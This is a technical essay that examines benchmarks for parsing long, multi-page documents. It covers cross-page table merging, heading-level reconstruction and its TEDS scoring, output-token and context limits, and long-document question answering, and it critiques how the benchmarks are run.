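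Zhou and colleagues found that a parser can get a high TEDS once it identifies the right pieces to merge, even if the merged table is incomplete or partly wrong. In some of their examples, a parser stacked the two parts of a row-spanning cell without restoring the cell, and the output often still scored higher than the unmerged pieces would have. They list a metric for the correctness of the merge as future work.

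TEDS has a similar problem with ordinary tables. Horn and Keuper constructed an example in which a parser turns 1.12 into 112 and +2.8 into −2.8. Each error changes a single character, so it barely affects the score. The score can drop much more for harmless differences, such as writing a formula's symbols as Unicode characters instead of LaTeX commands, or repeating a spanning cell's value in each row it covered.

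Switching to GriTS would not solve this, since its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.70, about the same as the 0.68 for TEDS. The four language models that Horn and Keuper tested as judges reached between 0.80 and 0.94. For comparison, each human rater correlated with the average of the other two at 0.89. (Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, but it had also written the hints about possible errors that the human raters saw.)

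The judges check whether each value still belongs to an identifiable row and column header. Some values fail this check when the South cell is not restored, so a judge might catch that error even though it lowers the TEDS score by only eight points. However, Horn and Keuper tested the judges on tables from single pages. A judge would also have to detect one missing region or one stray header among hundreds of rows.

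As with paragraphs, merging two complete, unrelated tables does not lower the truncated-table score. It should lower the ordinary table score, because the merged table can match only one of the two originals. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) uses CrossTabBench, which directly measures whether a parser merges the right tables. It contains 890 pairs of pages, of which 491 have a split table to rebuild and 399 do not. A parser that merged every pair would find all the split tables, but 45% of its merges would be wrong.

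### Merging by rules

PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5 are the only parsers in the original test that merge tables across pages, and both use explicit rules to do it. They score 83.07 and 88.14 on truncated tables, about 20 and 25 points above the no-merge level. Neither joins tables split within a page, and they score only 54 and 55 on those tables.

The two parsers are almost equally good at identifying which pieces to join across pages, with F1 scores of 86.73 and 87.88. Yet MinerU2.5 leads by eight points on two-page tables, compared with only 2.3 points on ordinary tables. Part of the remaining gap may come from cells split by the page break, since *MinerU-Popo* notes that PaddleOCR's merging step cannot unify them. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 leads by eight points on three-page tables, but there are only 13 of these, so a few failed merges could explain the difference.

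*LingDT-VL-OCR*, which targets long financial documents, joins two tables only if nothing but page headers and footers separates them. The program in *MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report* detects a repeated header by comparing the two tables' first rows, and deletes the second table's if they are identical.

Such rules depend on the parser reading both pages consistently. If it misreads one letter of the header on page 9, an exact comparison fails and the header stays in the table. If page 9 had no header, a parser might also drop the blank region column and output only two columns. A rule that requires equal column counts would then prevent a merge with the three-column table on page 8.

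### Merging by model

Developers also use models for some of the decisions. In *MinerU2.5-Pro*, rules still pick the candidates, and the model receives only the text of the rows next to the page break. For each column, it classifies the text on either side of the break as one cell or two.

The cost table shows why the program has to decide column by column whether to merge cells across a page break. Suppose the break had come one line later, after the complete row for roof repairs. Page 9 would then start with a blank region cell, "Rent" and 15. The program should merge only the region cells, because the items and costs are separate. Treating every column the same way would either lose the region or produce an item called "Repairs to warehouse roofs Rent".

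*MinerU-Popo* uses the same approach. Its rules for picking candidates compare the column counts and widths of the two tables and look for words such as "continued" in the caption. The model then outputs a 1 for each column whose cells belong together and a 0 for each column whose cells are separate. For the original break, the answer would be 1, 1, 1, because every cell in the "warehouse roofs" row continues one on page 8. (*MinerU2.5-Pro* uses the same two labels but explains them the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

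MinerU-Popo gets 92.7% of these decisions right on its own test set. The set contains 1,317 cell-level decisions, so the figure probably refers to columns rather than whole tables. If so, and if errors in different columns were independent, the chance of getting all six columns of a table right would be

$$0.927^6\approx 0.63$$

Errors within a table probably cluster, which would make the real figure higher. Some wrong decisions also do more damage than others. Failing to rejoin a label leaves a stray piece of text, but merging two separate costs of 5 and 15 could produce a cost of 515.

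Deciding whether a table continues on the next page may be the easiest part of handling split tables, at least in scientific articles. *POTATR* (2026) tests a small single-page table extractor on documents with multi-page tables, where it scores 0.671 on GriTS. The paper adds a classifier that takes both pages as input and predicts whether the table continues. The classifier finds 99.5% of the continuations, and stacking the tables closes 63% of the gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro, bringing the combined system to about 0.835. *POTATR* attributes the remaining gap to errors in reading pages with multi-page tables and to tables split within a page, which the added step does not merge. Financial reports may be harder for the classifier, because a new table often has the same columns as the one before it.

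The model in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* first parses each page separately, then processes the images of neighbouring pages together to rebuild any table that continues from one to the next. It can therefore use lines and spacing that are missing from the text of the rows on either side of the page break. It has only 0.8 billion parameters, but it has the highest truncated-table score on MPDocBench-Parse among the models the report compares.

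### Better models or a different run protocol

In October 2026, *Unlimited OCR Works 2* reported much higher truncated-table scores for general-purpose models. The scores for older models in the table come from the original test.

| Model | Ordinary tables | Truncated tables |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (older) | 81.68 | 61.26 |
| Qwen3.6-plus (older) | 82.99 | 60.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.89 | 67.18 |
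| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.70 | 70.71 |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.91 | 76.51 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.45 | 81.57 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 83.15 | 87.41 |
| DeepSeek-4.1-Flash | 80.14 | 87.72 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next | 86.24 | 88.36 |

The scores near 88 cannot come from better reading alone, because even perfectly read pieces would average only about 65 without merging. These models' outputs must contain merged versions of most of the tables. Qwen3.8-Max scores only 2.5 points above the best parser that doesn't merge across pages, so it may have merged a few tables or just read the pieces well.

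The original test probably ran Gemini 3.1 Pro one page at a time. When given whole documents, the model did well on the split tables in *PubTables-v2*. Much of the 26-point difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.8-Flash could therefore come from the number of pages per call, and the newer models may not be better at merging tables.

The results for the two Qwen3.8 models also suggest a difference in protocol. The models read ordinary tables equally well, but Qwen3.8-Max scores 21 points lower on truncated ones. Its reading-order error, however, is about a third of Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next's (0.097 compared with 0.277). We would expect this pattern if the team ran Qwen3.8-Max one page at a time and Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next on whole documents. But the models themselves may also differ. For example, Qwen3.8-Max may start a new table on each page even when it receives both pages.

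A model can take in several pages at once and still fail to merge tables split across them. The original Unlimited-OCR was designed for multi-page input but scored only 60.76 on truncated tables. Unlimited-OCR 2, trained on documents with repaired page breaks, scores 89.54. Its score on ordinary tables also rose, from 73.51 to 87.78, so better reading accounts for part of the gain. The rest probably comes from merging, since a perfect reader that left every table split would still score more than 20 points lower on truncated tables.

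## Heading levels that no single page shows

When a table crosses a page break, each page at least contains part of it. A heading's own page may contain no evidence of its level. Suppose the pump manual has these five headings, with the # signs that mark their levels in Markdown:

| Page | Heading | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner's manual | # |
| 2 | Installation | ## |
| 4 | Wiring | ### |
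| 6 | Maintenance | ## |
| 16 | Seals | ### |

The heading "Seals" on page 16 belongs under "Maintenance", which appears ten pages earlier. On page 16 it is a bold line above some text, so a model that receives only this page could reasonably mark it with one, two or three # signs. A section number such as 3.1 would show the level, but many documents have none. Type size helps only in comparison with headings on other pages.

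Even comparing headings across the whole document can fail to show their levels. Ma, Lin and Parameswaran (2026), in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis*, call a document well-formatted if, roughly, all subheadings of a heading look alike and each heading style always appears under the same parent style. Only 23% of 600 documents met this standard, compared with 52% in a sample of 3,919 PDFs with built-in tables of contents.

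Some parsers also have too few labels for heading levels. According to *MinerU-Popo*, GLM-OCR only distinguishes the document title from all other headings, and Dolphin has three levels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Heading Hierarchy Reconstruction for Complex and Long Documents with Level-Wise Multimodal Memory* that the heading trees in MPDocBench-Parse average 3.35 levels, with a maximum of nine.

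### Scoring a heading tree

Zhou and colleagues build the predicted tree from the # signs alone. A program goes through the headings in order and makes each one a child of the nearest earlier heading with fewer # signs, or of an extra root node if there is none. They use TEDS to compare this tree with the correct one, which comes from the annotators' parent links. The manual's tree has six nodes, including the root, so each edit in the table below lowers the score by about 17 points.

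| Output | # signs per heading | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0 | 100 |
| "Seals" missing | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 1 | 83 |
| "Seals" one level too high | 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 67 |
| "Maintenance" one level too low | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 33 |
| A title and one level below it | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 33 |
| All headings on one level | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 0 |

No single edit moves a heading, so a misplaced heading counts as a deletion and an insertion, while a missing one counts only as an insertion. A parser could therefore raise its score by leaving out headings it cannot place. One mistake can also misplace the headings below it. If "Maintenance" has one # too many, it ends up under "Installation" and "Seals" moves with it, which doubles the number of edits.

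Ignoring the levels usually costs less than in this small example, because most headings in a longer document have no subheadings. Suppose a parser finds all *n* headings, marks the title correctly and puts everything else on one level below it. If *L* headings have no subheadings, then *n* − 1 − *L* headings besides the title have lost theirs, and each costs two edits:

$$\mathrm{TEDS}=1-\frac{2\,(n-1-L)}{n+1}$$

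MPDocBench-Parse has about 15 headings per document. If ten of them have no subheadings, which is only a guess, this parser would score 50 out of 100. If it put the title on the same level as the other headings, it would score 37.5.

### Results on two benchmarks

Of the 19 models in the original MPDocBench-Parse test, FireRed-OCR has the highest heading score, at 50.84, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest, at 26.94. If the rough baseline is right, the best model scores about the same as a parser that finds every heading but barely distinguishes levels. The score also counts missing and misread headings, so FireRed-OCR may distinguish levels better than that parser but lose points for those other errors.

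Other results also suggest that a parser can reach 50 with few or no heading levels. Dolphin-v2 comes second in the test with 50.04. On *LongDocBench*, MinerU2.5-Pro, GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 all average 0.52, although *MinerU-Popo* lists heading levels as unsupported in MinerU, partly supported in GLM-OCR and supported in PaddleOCR. TextIn has the highest score there, 0.55, but annotators made the correct trees by editing its output, which may have given it an advantage.

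Scores vary more between document types than between parsers. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scores 77.50 on academic papers and 26.17 on magazines, where no model gets above 28.93. Papers tend to have numbered headings in bold, while magazines often have inconsistent heading styles and levels that depend on meaning. *LongDocBench* shows a similar difference, with scores of 0.69 to 0.82 on papers and 0.37 to 0.46 on textbooks.

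Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, does worse on papers (18.62) than on magazines (25.71). The numbered headings in papers should be easy for a model that reads the text well, so the problem may be how it marks them. For example, it might restart at a single # on every page.

A model can find the headings in a document and still get their levels wrong. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, FireRed-OCR found and transcribed almost every heading in a document about the economy but scored only 25%. It put "Further Slowdown Expected in 2023" on the same level as its parent, "Global Economic Outlook", and made similar errors throughout the document.

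Unlimited-OCR 2 has since reached a heading score of 60.10, up from 31.58 for its predecessor. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* acknowledges that the model's attention mechanism keeps no global information about the document, which limits how well it can identify heading hierarchies. Some of the gain may come from the training data, which the developers corrected with MinerU-Popo. Access to the whole document does not guarantee a good score. Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash probably received all the pages at once, and they merged most split tables, but their heading scores are only 43.05, 45.09 and 32.10.

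### Assigning levels to known headings

Chen and colleagues isolated errors in heading level by giving each method the correct headings, with their positions and order. One method, a script from MinerU, sends the text of all the headings to a language model in a single list. With Qwen3.6-Plus, it averaged 71.26 on MPDocBench-Parse. The same model scored 32.06 in Zhou and colleagues' test, where it had to find the headings itself and probably received one page at a time. The 39-point difference combines the effects of receiving correct headings and receiving them all at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

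Page images further improve the score of Chen and colleagues' own method, from 66.78 to 76.60. Both scores pool all documents, so documents with more headings count more. Even with page images and perfect headings as input, the method falls more than 20 points short of a perfect score.

Some of this may be disagreement about the correct answer, since Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators sometimes divided documents differently. But people can agree closely on heading levels. Two annotators independently annotated each document in CLDoc-HHRBench, a benchmark Chen and colleagues built from longer documents, and their trees had an average similarity of 0.967.

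### Aligning levels between chunks

MinerU-Popo's model assigns levels using only the headings and images of the pages they appear on, and it can output any number of levels. As with split paragraphs, the program processes long documents in overlapping chunks. For heading levels, it places the chunk boundaries at pages with many headings, so neighbouring chunks share more of them.

A chunk that starts in the middle of the manual lacks the title, so the model may label "Maintenance" as level 1 and "Seals" as level 2. The program corrects this by comparing the headings that both chunks contain:

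$$\ell'_y=\ell_y+\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{a\in O}\left(\ell^{\,\text{previous}}_a-\ell^{\,\text{current}}_a\right)$$

Here *O* is the set of shared headings, ℓ*y* is the level the model gave heading *y* in the current chunk, and ℓ′*y* is the corrected level. If "Maintenance" is the only shared heading and has level 2 in the previous chunk but level 1 in the current one, the difference is 1. The program adds 1 to every level in the current chunk, which correctly puts "Seals" on level 3.

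On its own test set, MinerU-Popo's heading trees reach a TEDS of 90.6, compared with 85.8 without chunking and 78.0 for Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model eight times as large. These scores are not comparable with those on MPDocBench-Parse. A language model labelled the test set, and more than half of the documents in the collection behind it are technical reports and academic papers, which tend to have regular headings.

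Chen and colleagues point out that one correction for a whole chunk cannot fix errors that differ within it. If the model had labelled "Maintenance" as level 1 but "Seals" correctly as level 3, adding 1 to both would correct "Maintenance" but make "Seals" wrong.

For each new page, their own method gives the model the earlier pages that contain the most recent heading of each level, rather than a fixed chunk. For "Seals", these are page 1 (the title), page 6 ("Maintenance") and page 4 ("Wiring"). The number of earlier pages therefore depends on the depth of the tree, not the length of the document. On CLDoc-HHRBench, whose documents average 45 pages, this method scores 91.07, compared with 83.61 for MinerU-Popo's chunking. Both used Qwen3.6-Plus and the correct headings, so the comparison tests the two strategies but not MinerU-Popo's fine-tuned model.

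Early mistakes can still affect later headings, because the method uses the levels it has already predicted to choose pages. When Chen and colleagues replaced those levels with the correct ones, the share of headings attached to the right parent rose from 84.8% to 91.6% on CLDoc-HHRBench. On the shorter documents of MPDocBench-Parse, the share barely changed (73.2% and 73.4%).

### Whether lost structure harms later use

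*MinerU-Popo* also tests whether its repairs help with question answering, using five English subsets of ViDoRe V3, a benchmark for retrieval from real documents. The baseline searches the parser's raw text. The MinerU-Popo version arranges the document as a tree and searches a short entry for each section, containing its heading path and a summary. Gemini 3 Flash answers the questions from the retrieved passages, and a language model grades the answers. Recall in the table is the share of the annotated evidence, by page area, that the retrieved passages cover.

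| Subset | Accuracy, raw text | Accuracy, tree | Recall, raw text | Recall, tree | Recall, tree with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 82.3 | 84.4 | 39.7 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| Finance | 48.7 | 49.5 | 32.4 | 40.5 | 48.7 |
| Human resources | 63.2 | 66.8 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 52.4 |
| Industry | 60.4 | 58.7 | 37.1 | 35.6 | 39.9 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 64.4 | 71.6 | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.6 |

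Accuracy rose on four subsets and fell on industry, where 63.6% of the questions ask for exact numbers or fine details that summaries often leave out. The last column fits this explanation, because recall on industry rises above the baseline when the search entries contain the full text instead of summaries.

However, the experiment does not show how much the heading levels or the merged paragraphs and tables contributed, because the tree version also divides the text differently and adds the path of headings to each search entry. Even a tree with many wrong levels might have improved retrieval, because each entry would include a few relevant words from the headings above it.

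*LongDocBench* tests this more directly by changing the heading tree while keeping the parsed text, questions and answering model the same. Answers based on human-verified trees were 45.95% correct, compared with 30.83% for trees from TextIn, the best parser in the heading test. Keyword search over fixed-length chunks, which ignores headings, got 32.98%. Correct headings thus helped considerably, but TextIn's were no better than having none.

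Ma, Lin and Parameswaran also changed only the heading tree. They gave an agent based on GPT-5.4 a list of a document's headings and a tool for opening sections. With all headings on one level below the first, the agent's average accuracy over four collections was 0.65. Accuracy rose to 0.73 when they arranged the same headings in a nested tree inferred from numbering and visual style. In the flat version, opening a section returned only the text before the next heading, so an agent that opened "Maintenance" would miss its subsection "Seals".

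Errors with the same TEDS can therefore have different consequences. If "Seals" is one level too high, the agent misses part of the maintenance instructions. If a later heading without subheadings, such as "Warranty", is wrongly placed under "Maintenance", the agent only gets some extra text. Each error takes two edits to correct.

The eight-point gain may overstate the benefit for ordinary documents, because Ma, Lin and Parameswaran joined several documents into one for each question, so the tree also helped the agent find the right document. Accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.74 on contracts and from 0.67 to 0.75 on financial filings, but did not improve on scientific papers (0.76 without the tree and 0.75 with it), probably because the model has already learned how papers are organised. Parsers also recover headings best from papers, so a test consisting mostly of papers would underestimate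 both how often parsers lose the structure and how much that matters.

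## Documents of a hundred pages and more

The longest documents in MPDocBench-Parse have about 30 pages. Unlimited-OCR, Baidu's first parser for long documents, accepts at most 40, so its inability to process a 50-page report all at once doesn't affect its score on the benchmark. A multi-page benchmark, like a single-page one, can thus miss failures that occur only in longer documents.

### Scores by page count

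Zhou and colleagues divided their documents into five groups by length and scored all 19 models on each group. The table shows the average for each kind of parser.

| Kind of parser | Up to 4 pages | 5–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 | 17 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline (6) | 87.4 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| End-to-end (8) | 85.9 | 82.8 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 81.0 |
| General-purpose (5) | 82.9 | 79.8 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 76.9 |

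Between the shortest and the longest documents, pipeline parsers lose about 3 points on average, end-to-end parsers 4.9 and general-purpose models 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that pipelines are more stable on multi-page documents. But all three groups' average scores are lowest at 9 to 12 pages and then partly recover, which would be odd if length itself caused the loss. The pattern also has exceptions, since Youtu-Parsing, a pipeline, loses 6.3 points, while the end-to-end Qianfan-OCR loses only 1.3.

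The models probably received one page at a time. If so, the number of other pages could not affect how well they read each page, and the longer documents must be harder for other reasons, such as more complex structure. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scores 2.6 points lower on the longest documents than on the shortest, but 6.9 points lower on documents with seven or more heading levels than on those with at most two.

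These scores also use a different average from the main results. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 has an overall score of 80.80 in the main results but at least 83.40 in every length group, which would be impossible if both used the same average. The scores by length may average only the tasks that occur in each document. A three-page document without a split table would then not be scored on one of the hardest tasks, while a long report usually would be. Part of the drop would then come from scoring more tasks, even if the parser read every page equally well.

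### Results on MarathonDocBench

MarathonDocBench, Baidu's set of 100 documents of 103 to 300 pages each, scores the same eight tasks as MPDocBench-Parse. Its human annotators checked less of the text than of the structure. A parser drafted the transcriptions page by page, a vision-language model reviewed them in several rounds, and people settled the disagreements it flagged. Mistakes the model did not flag could therefore remain in the ground truth.

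*Unlimited OCR Works 2* names the two parsers that labelled the training data for Unlimited-OCR 2, MinerU2.5-Pro and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, but not the parser that drafted the benchmark's ground truth. If it was one of those two, Unlimited-OCR 2 may have learned some of the formatting conventions and uncorrected errors in the ground truth.

The table compares the nine models that have scores on both benchmarks. Lower text errors are better.

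| Model | MPDocBench-Parse | MarathonDocBench | Text error, MPDocBench-Parse | Text error, MarathonDocBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited-OCR 2 | 84.59 | 77.06 | 0.052 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.30 | 22.93 | 0.057 | 0.600 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next | 77.36 | 27.83 | 0.078 | 0.544 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 76.25 | 28.61 | 0.081 | 0.519 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.79 | 26.97 | 0.070 | 0.516 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.02 | 7.51 | 0.111 | 0.860 |
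| DeepSeek-4.1-Flash | 66.25 | 12.34 | 0.114 | 0.740 |
| Minimax-M3 | 62.65 | 17.97 | 0.167 | 0.659 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.77 | 33.74 | 0.162 | 0.475 |

Unlimited-OCR 2 loses 7.5 points, while the eight general-purpose models lose between 27 and 61. Among those eight, Qwen3.8-Max falls from first to fifth and Kimi-K3 rises from last to first. Their rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.07, but 0.61 without Kimi-K3, so the sample is too small to show how well one score predicts the other.

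The text errors probably arise because large parts of the documents are missing from the outputs, or because the outputs contain a lot of text that does not belong there. Harder pages can't be the main cause, because Unlimited-OCR 2 has a text error of only 0.104 on the same documents. A model that gets about 94% of the text right in shorter documents is also unlikely to start misreading more than half of the characters in longer ones.

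### Output limits

Every call to a model has a maximum number of output tokens. If a document has *N* pages that need *t* tokens each, and the limit is *B* tokens, the output can cover at most this share of the document:

$$c=\min\left(1,\frac{B}{Nt}\right)$$

A model that transcribes perfectly until it reaches the limit will have a text error of about 1 − *c*. The table shows *c*, the share covered, at 1,024 tokens per page, as in Baidu's speed tests.

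| Output limit (tokens) | 30-page document | 200-page document |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 53% | 8% |
| 32,768 | 100% | 16% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 32% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 64% |

An output limit of 32,768 tokens would have no effect on a 30-page document but would cut off 84% of a 200-page one. On 200-page documents, limits between about 29,000 and 108,000 tokens would be enough to produce the text errors of all eight general-purpose models, even if the models read every character correctly. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* does not report these models' limits, so this calculation shows only that output limits could explain the results.

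Its predecessor, *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), names two main obstacles to parsing long documents in one call: models have output limits, and they write more slowly as the output grows.

### Too many page images

The page images also take up space. A model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, has to hold both the images and the output. *DocTrace* (2026), which presents a system for answering questions about long documents, gives the number of tokens that Qwen3-VL uses for an image of *W* by *H* pixels:

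$$v=\left\lfloor\frac{WH}{1024}\right\rfloor+8$$

The model first rounds both dimensions to multiples of 32. An A4 page 1,024 pixels high takes about 744 tokens, and one 1,568 pixels high takes about 1,723. With another 1,024 tokens per page for the output, a context window of 262,144 tokens has room for

$$N_{\max}=\frac{262{,}144}{744+1{,}024}\approx 148$$

pages at the lower resolution and 95 at the higher one. Many of the documents in MarathonDocBench would not fit.

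Shrinking the images makes room for more pages but can make small print unreadable, and some services do it automatically. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) used an interface to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accepts at most 100 images per request and merges pages when a document is longer. Documents of 50 to 100 pages averaged about 914 tokens per page, compared with about 60 for documents of 100 to 150 pages. MarathonDocBench does not test Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a similar limit on another model would affect every document in the benchmark, since the shortest has 103 pages.

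Low resolution can also make a model repeat itself. In an internal test by Baidu's team, the text error of the original Unlimited-OCR was 0.036 on two-page documents, 0.057 on 20-page documents and 0.107 on documents of 40 pages or more. In the longest documents, about 3% of the 35-token sequences in the output were repeats. *Unlimited OCR Works* traces most of the repetition errors to small text that was hard to read at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The increase in error may not come from length alone, because the test used different documents at each length and as few as ten per group.

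### Skipped and repeated pages

A model may also lose its place. Suppose the pump manual had 200 pages, and every repair procedure began with the sentence "Disconnect the pump before you begin". After transcribing this sentence from page 60, the model has to continue with the next line on that page. If it finds its place by looking for the words it has just written, it could instead continue from page 140 and skip 80 pages, or go back to page 20 and transcribe 40 pages again.

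In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of plain text that were well within their context windows. The models failed on many of them, and more often on longer strings. To test the effect of repetition, the researchers repeated a short block until the string had 1,000 tokens, then changed some tokens at random. The fewer tokens they changed, the less often the models copied the string exactly. Wen and colleagues argue that models tend to match nearby text instead of tracking their position in the string.

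*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports similar failures for Qwen3.5. When copying strings of 300 identical characters, the model sometimes wrote too many, stopped too early or returned nothing. Across all lengths, it returned 112 empty outputs, none for random strings. Real documents are less repetitive than these strings, and both experiments used text rather than page images, so the results do not show how often models skip pages.

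Repetition can also use up the output limit. In *LongWeave* (2025), a benchmark for writing long texts, smaller reasoning models often repeated large chunks of the input until they reached the limit. A parser that did this on page 30 would never get to page 31, even if the limit was high enough for a complete transcription.

*Unlimited OCR Works 2* instead attributes the general-purpose models' decline mainly to "attention diffusion", in which a model spreads its attention over too many tokens. It does not test whether output limits or reduced image resolution could explain the decline.

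### How Unlimited-OCR 2 handles long documents

A typical language model attends to all earlier tokens, including those of the page images, each time it generates a new one. The original Unlimited-OCR attends to all the page images but only the last 128 tokens of its own output. This stops the output from filling the memory, but the computation per token still grows with the number of images. At its multi-page setting of 256 tokens per page, a 200-page document would need 51,200 image tokens, more than the model's 32K limit.

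Unlimited-OCR 2 also limits how much of the images the model attends to. Its page gate restricts attention to the image of the page the model is transcribing. Its token sieve then scores small blocks of that image and keeps a fixed number of the most relevant ones. The model combines these blocks with the most recent text, so the work for each new token stays nearly constant as the document grows.

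All the images would still take up memory, so the program also divides the document into chunks. The project page for the two models, Baidu's *Unlimited-OCR* (2026), gives settings with ten pages per chunk. Neighbouring chunks share one page, and the model carries over its stored data for that page and the end of the text it has written. On MarathonDocBench, chunking reduced the peak memory for this stored data from 47.00 to 1.77 gigabytes.

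A 200-page document becomes 23 chunks under these settings, so the model never processes more than ten pages at once. The output limit also grows with the document because the published code allows 8,000 tokens per page. Another program then converts the model's output to Markdown and applies merging rules. Those rules may therefore account for part of the model's apparent success on split paragraphs and tables.

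Baidu warns that processing a document in smaller chunks makes cross-page merging worse, because text and tables that continue into the next chunk lose their context. The model's truncated-table score falls from 89.54 on MPDocBench-Parse to 71.11 on the longer documents, and its heading score falls from 60.10 to 48.20. These two drops account for about half of the fall in its overall score. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* describes the model's accuracy as "length-invariant", but its text error doubles between the two benchmarks. The benchmarks use different documents, so the increase could come from harder pages rather than from length.

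### Separating long inputs from long outputs

Baidu's team built both MarathonDocBench and the winning model, produced all nine scores, and included no pipeline parsers in the comparison. This omission matters because a pipeline reads each page separately, so it should read page 200 as accurately as page 2. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a pipeline parser, is less than four points behind Unlimited-OCR 2 on MPDocBench-Parse and might be close on longer documents too. A page-by-page parser evidently handled all 100 documents well enough to draft the annotations. That parser would have an unfair advantage in the test, but the team could have included others.

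*Unlimited OCR Works 2* also does not state how many pages the general-purpose models received per call. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably received many pages at once, because its text error would be unlikely to have risen from 0.070 to 0.516 if it had transcribed the documents one page at a time. Its MPDocBench-Parse score probably comes from page-by-page runs, so its 45-point drop may reflect both longer documents and more pages per call.

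Three runs of the same model on the same 200-page documents would help separate the possible causes:

| Run | Pages sent per call | Pages transcribed per call |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 200 | 200 |
| Long input, short output | 200 | 10 |
| Short chunks | 10 | 10 |

All three runs would need the same image resolution and rules for joining outputs. If the model did well with short chunks but badly when it received 200 pages and had to transcribe only ten, the long input would be the problem. If it failed only when transcribing the whole document, the long output would be the problem. The tester could then check whether each output ended at the token limit and, if so, let the model continue in another call. Outputs that ended early without reaching the limit, or that skipped pages, would point to a failure of the model itself.

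The run with short chunks would also be a fairer comparison with Unlimited-OCR 2, which works in short chunks. If Gemini-3.8-Flash scored about 70 this way, its score of 28.61 would mostly reflect how Baidu's team ran it. A developer could then use the model for long reports by splitting them into short chunks.

Independent evidence on parsing at this length is scarce, but Ak and colleagues at Amazon found a similar problem in question answering. When they sent whole PDFs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy fell sharply on longer documents, mostly because requests failed and the model returned no answer.

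## Answering questions about long documents

A question about a long document usually depends on only a few of its pages. If page 12 of a pump's manual states how long the warranty lasts, a model can answer a question about it from that page alone, even if it would misread half of the manual. A question-answering benchmark therefore detects an error in a paragraph or table split across pages only if one of its questions depends on that text. But it can expose failures that a parsing benchmark does not test for, because the model has to find the right pages among dozens and combine their contents.

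### Scores on one page and on fifty

Many models score above 90 on DocVQA, where each question comes with a single page. *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists six models' published scores on DocVQA and MMLongBench-Doc beside the paper's own results on its July 2026 benchmark of artificial reports. Documents average 47.5 pages in MMLongBench-Doc and 51.1 in SynthDocBench.

| Model | DocVQA | MMLongBench-Doc | SynthDocBench |
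|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 96.5 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 95.1 | 24.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.7 | 25.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.4 | 45.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.0 | 40.1 | 31.4 |

The six models' scores span only 4.5 points on DocVQA, but 33 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 64 on SynthDocBench. InternVL3-78B ranks second on DocVQA and last on MMLongBench-Doc. DocVQA scores have a rank correlation of 0.03 with MMLongBench-Doc scores and 0.20 with SynthDocBench scores, while the two long-document benchmarks have a rank correlation of 0.66 with each other. Six models are too few for reliable correlations, but DocVQA scores are clearly not much help in choosing which of these models to use on a long report.

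The questions and the scoring also differ, so Qwen3-VL-235B's fall from 96.5 to 57.0 does not isolate the effect of the extra pages. DocVQA results normally use a text-similarity score that allows for small spelling differences. MMLongBench-Doc counts correct answers, including correct refusals when a document has no answer. On SynthDocBench, GPT-5 grades each response from 0 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counts as correct. In a separate check, lowering that threshold to 4 raised GPT-4o's score from 43.4 to 62.7, so these scores depend partly on the chosen threshold. The order of the three models in the check stayed the same.

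The published scores also come from runs with different protocols, and some are hard to reconcile. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 45.1 on MMLongBench-Doc, but Nguyen and Loy list 59.5 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. They also list 42.8 for GPT-4o instead of 46.3.

All six models predate the strongest ones available in late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score in Nguyen and Loy's comparison (59.5), belongs to an older generation. Such results can go out of date quickly. Among small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.4 on MMLongBench-Doc, while Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, scored 57.1, the same as the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B.

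### Artificial reports with known answers

In real documents, length, layout and difficulty tend to vary together, so it is hard to tell why a model got a question wrong. Verma and colleagues used language models to generate 200 reports in which they could vary such features separately. A program picked one of six layouts for each report. It favoured layouts that suited the topic in 60% of cases and picked at random in the rest, so that a model could not rely on the topic to predict the layout.

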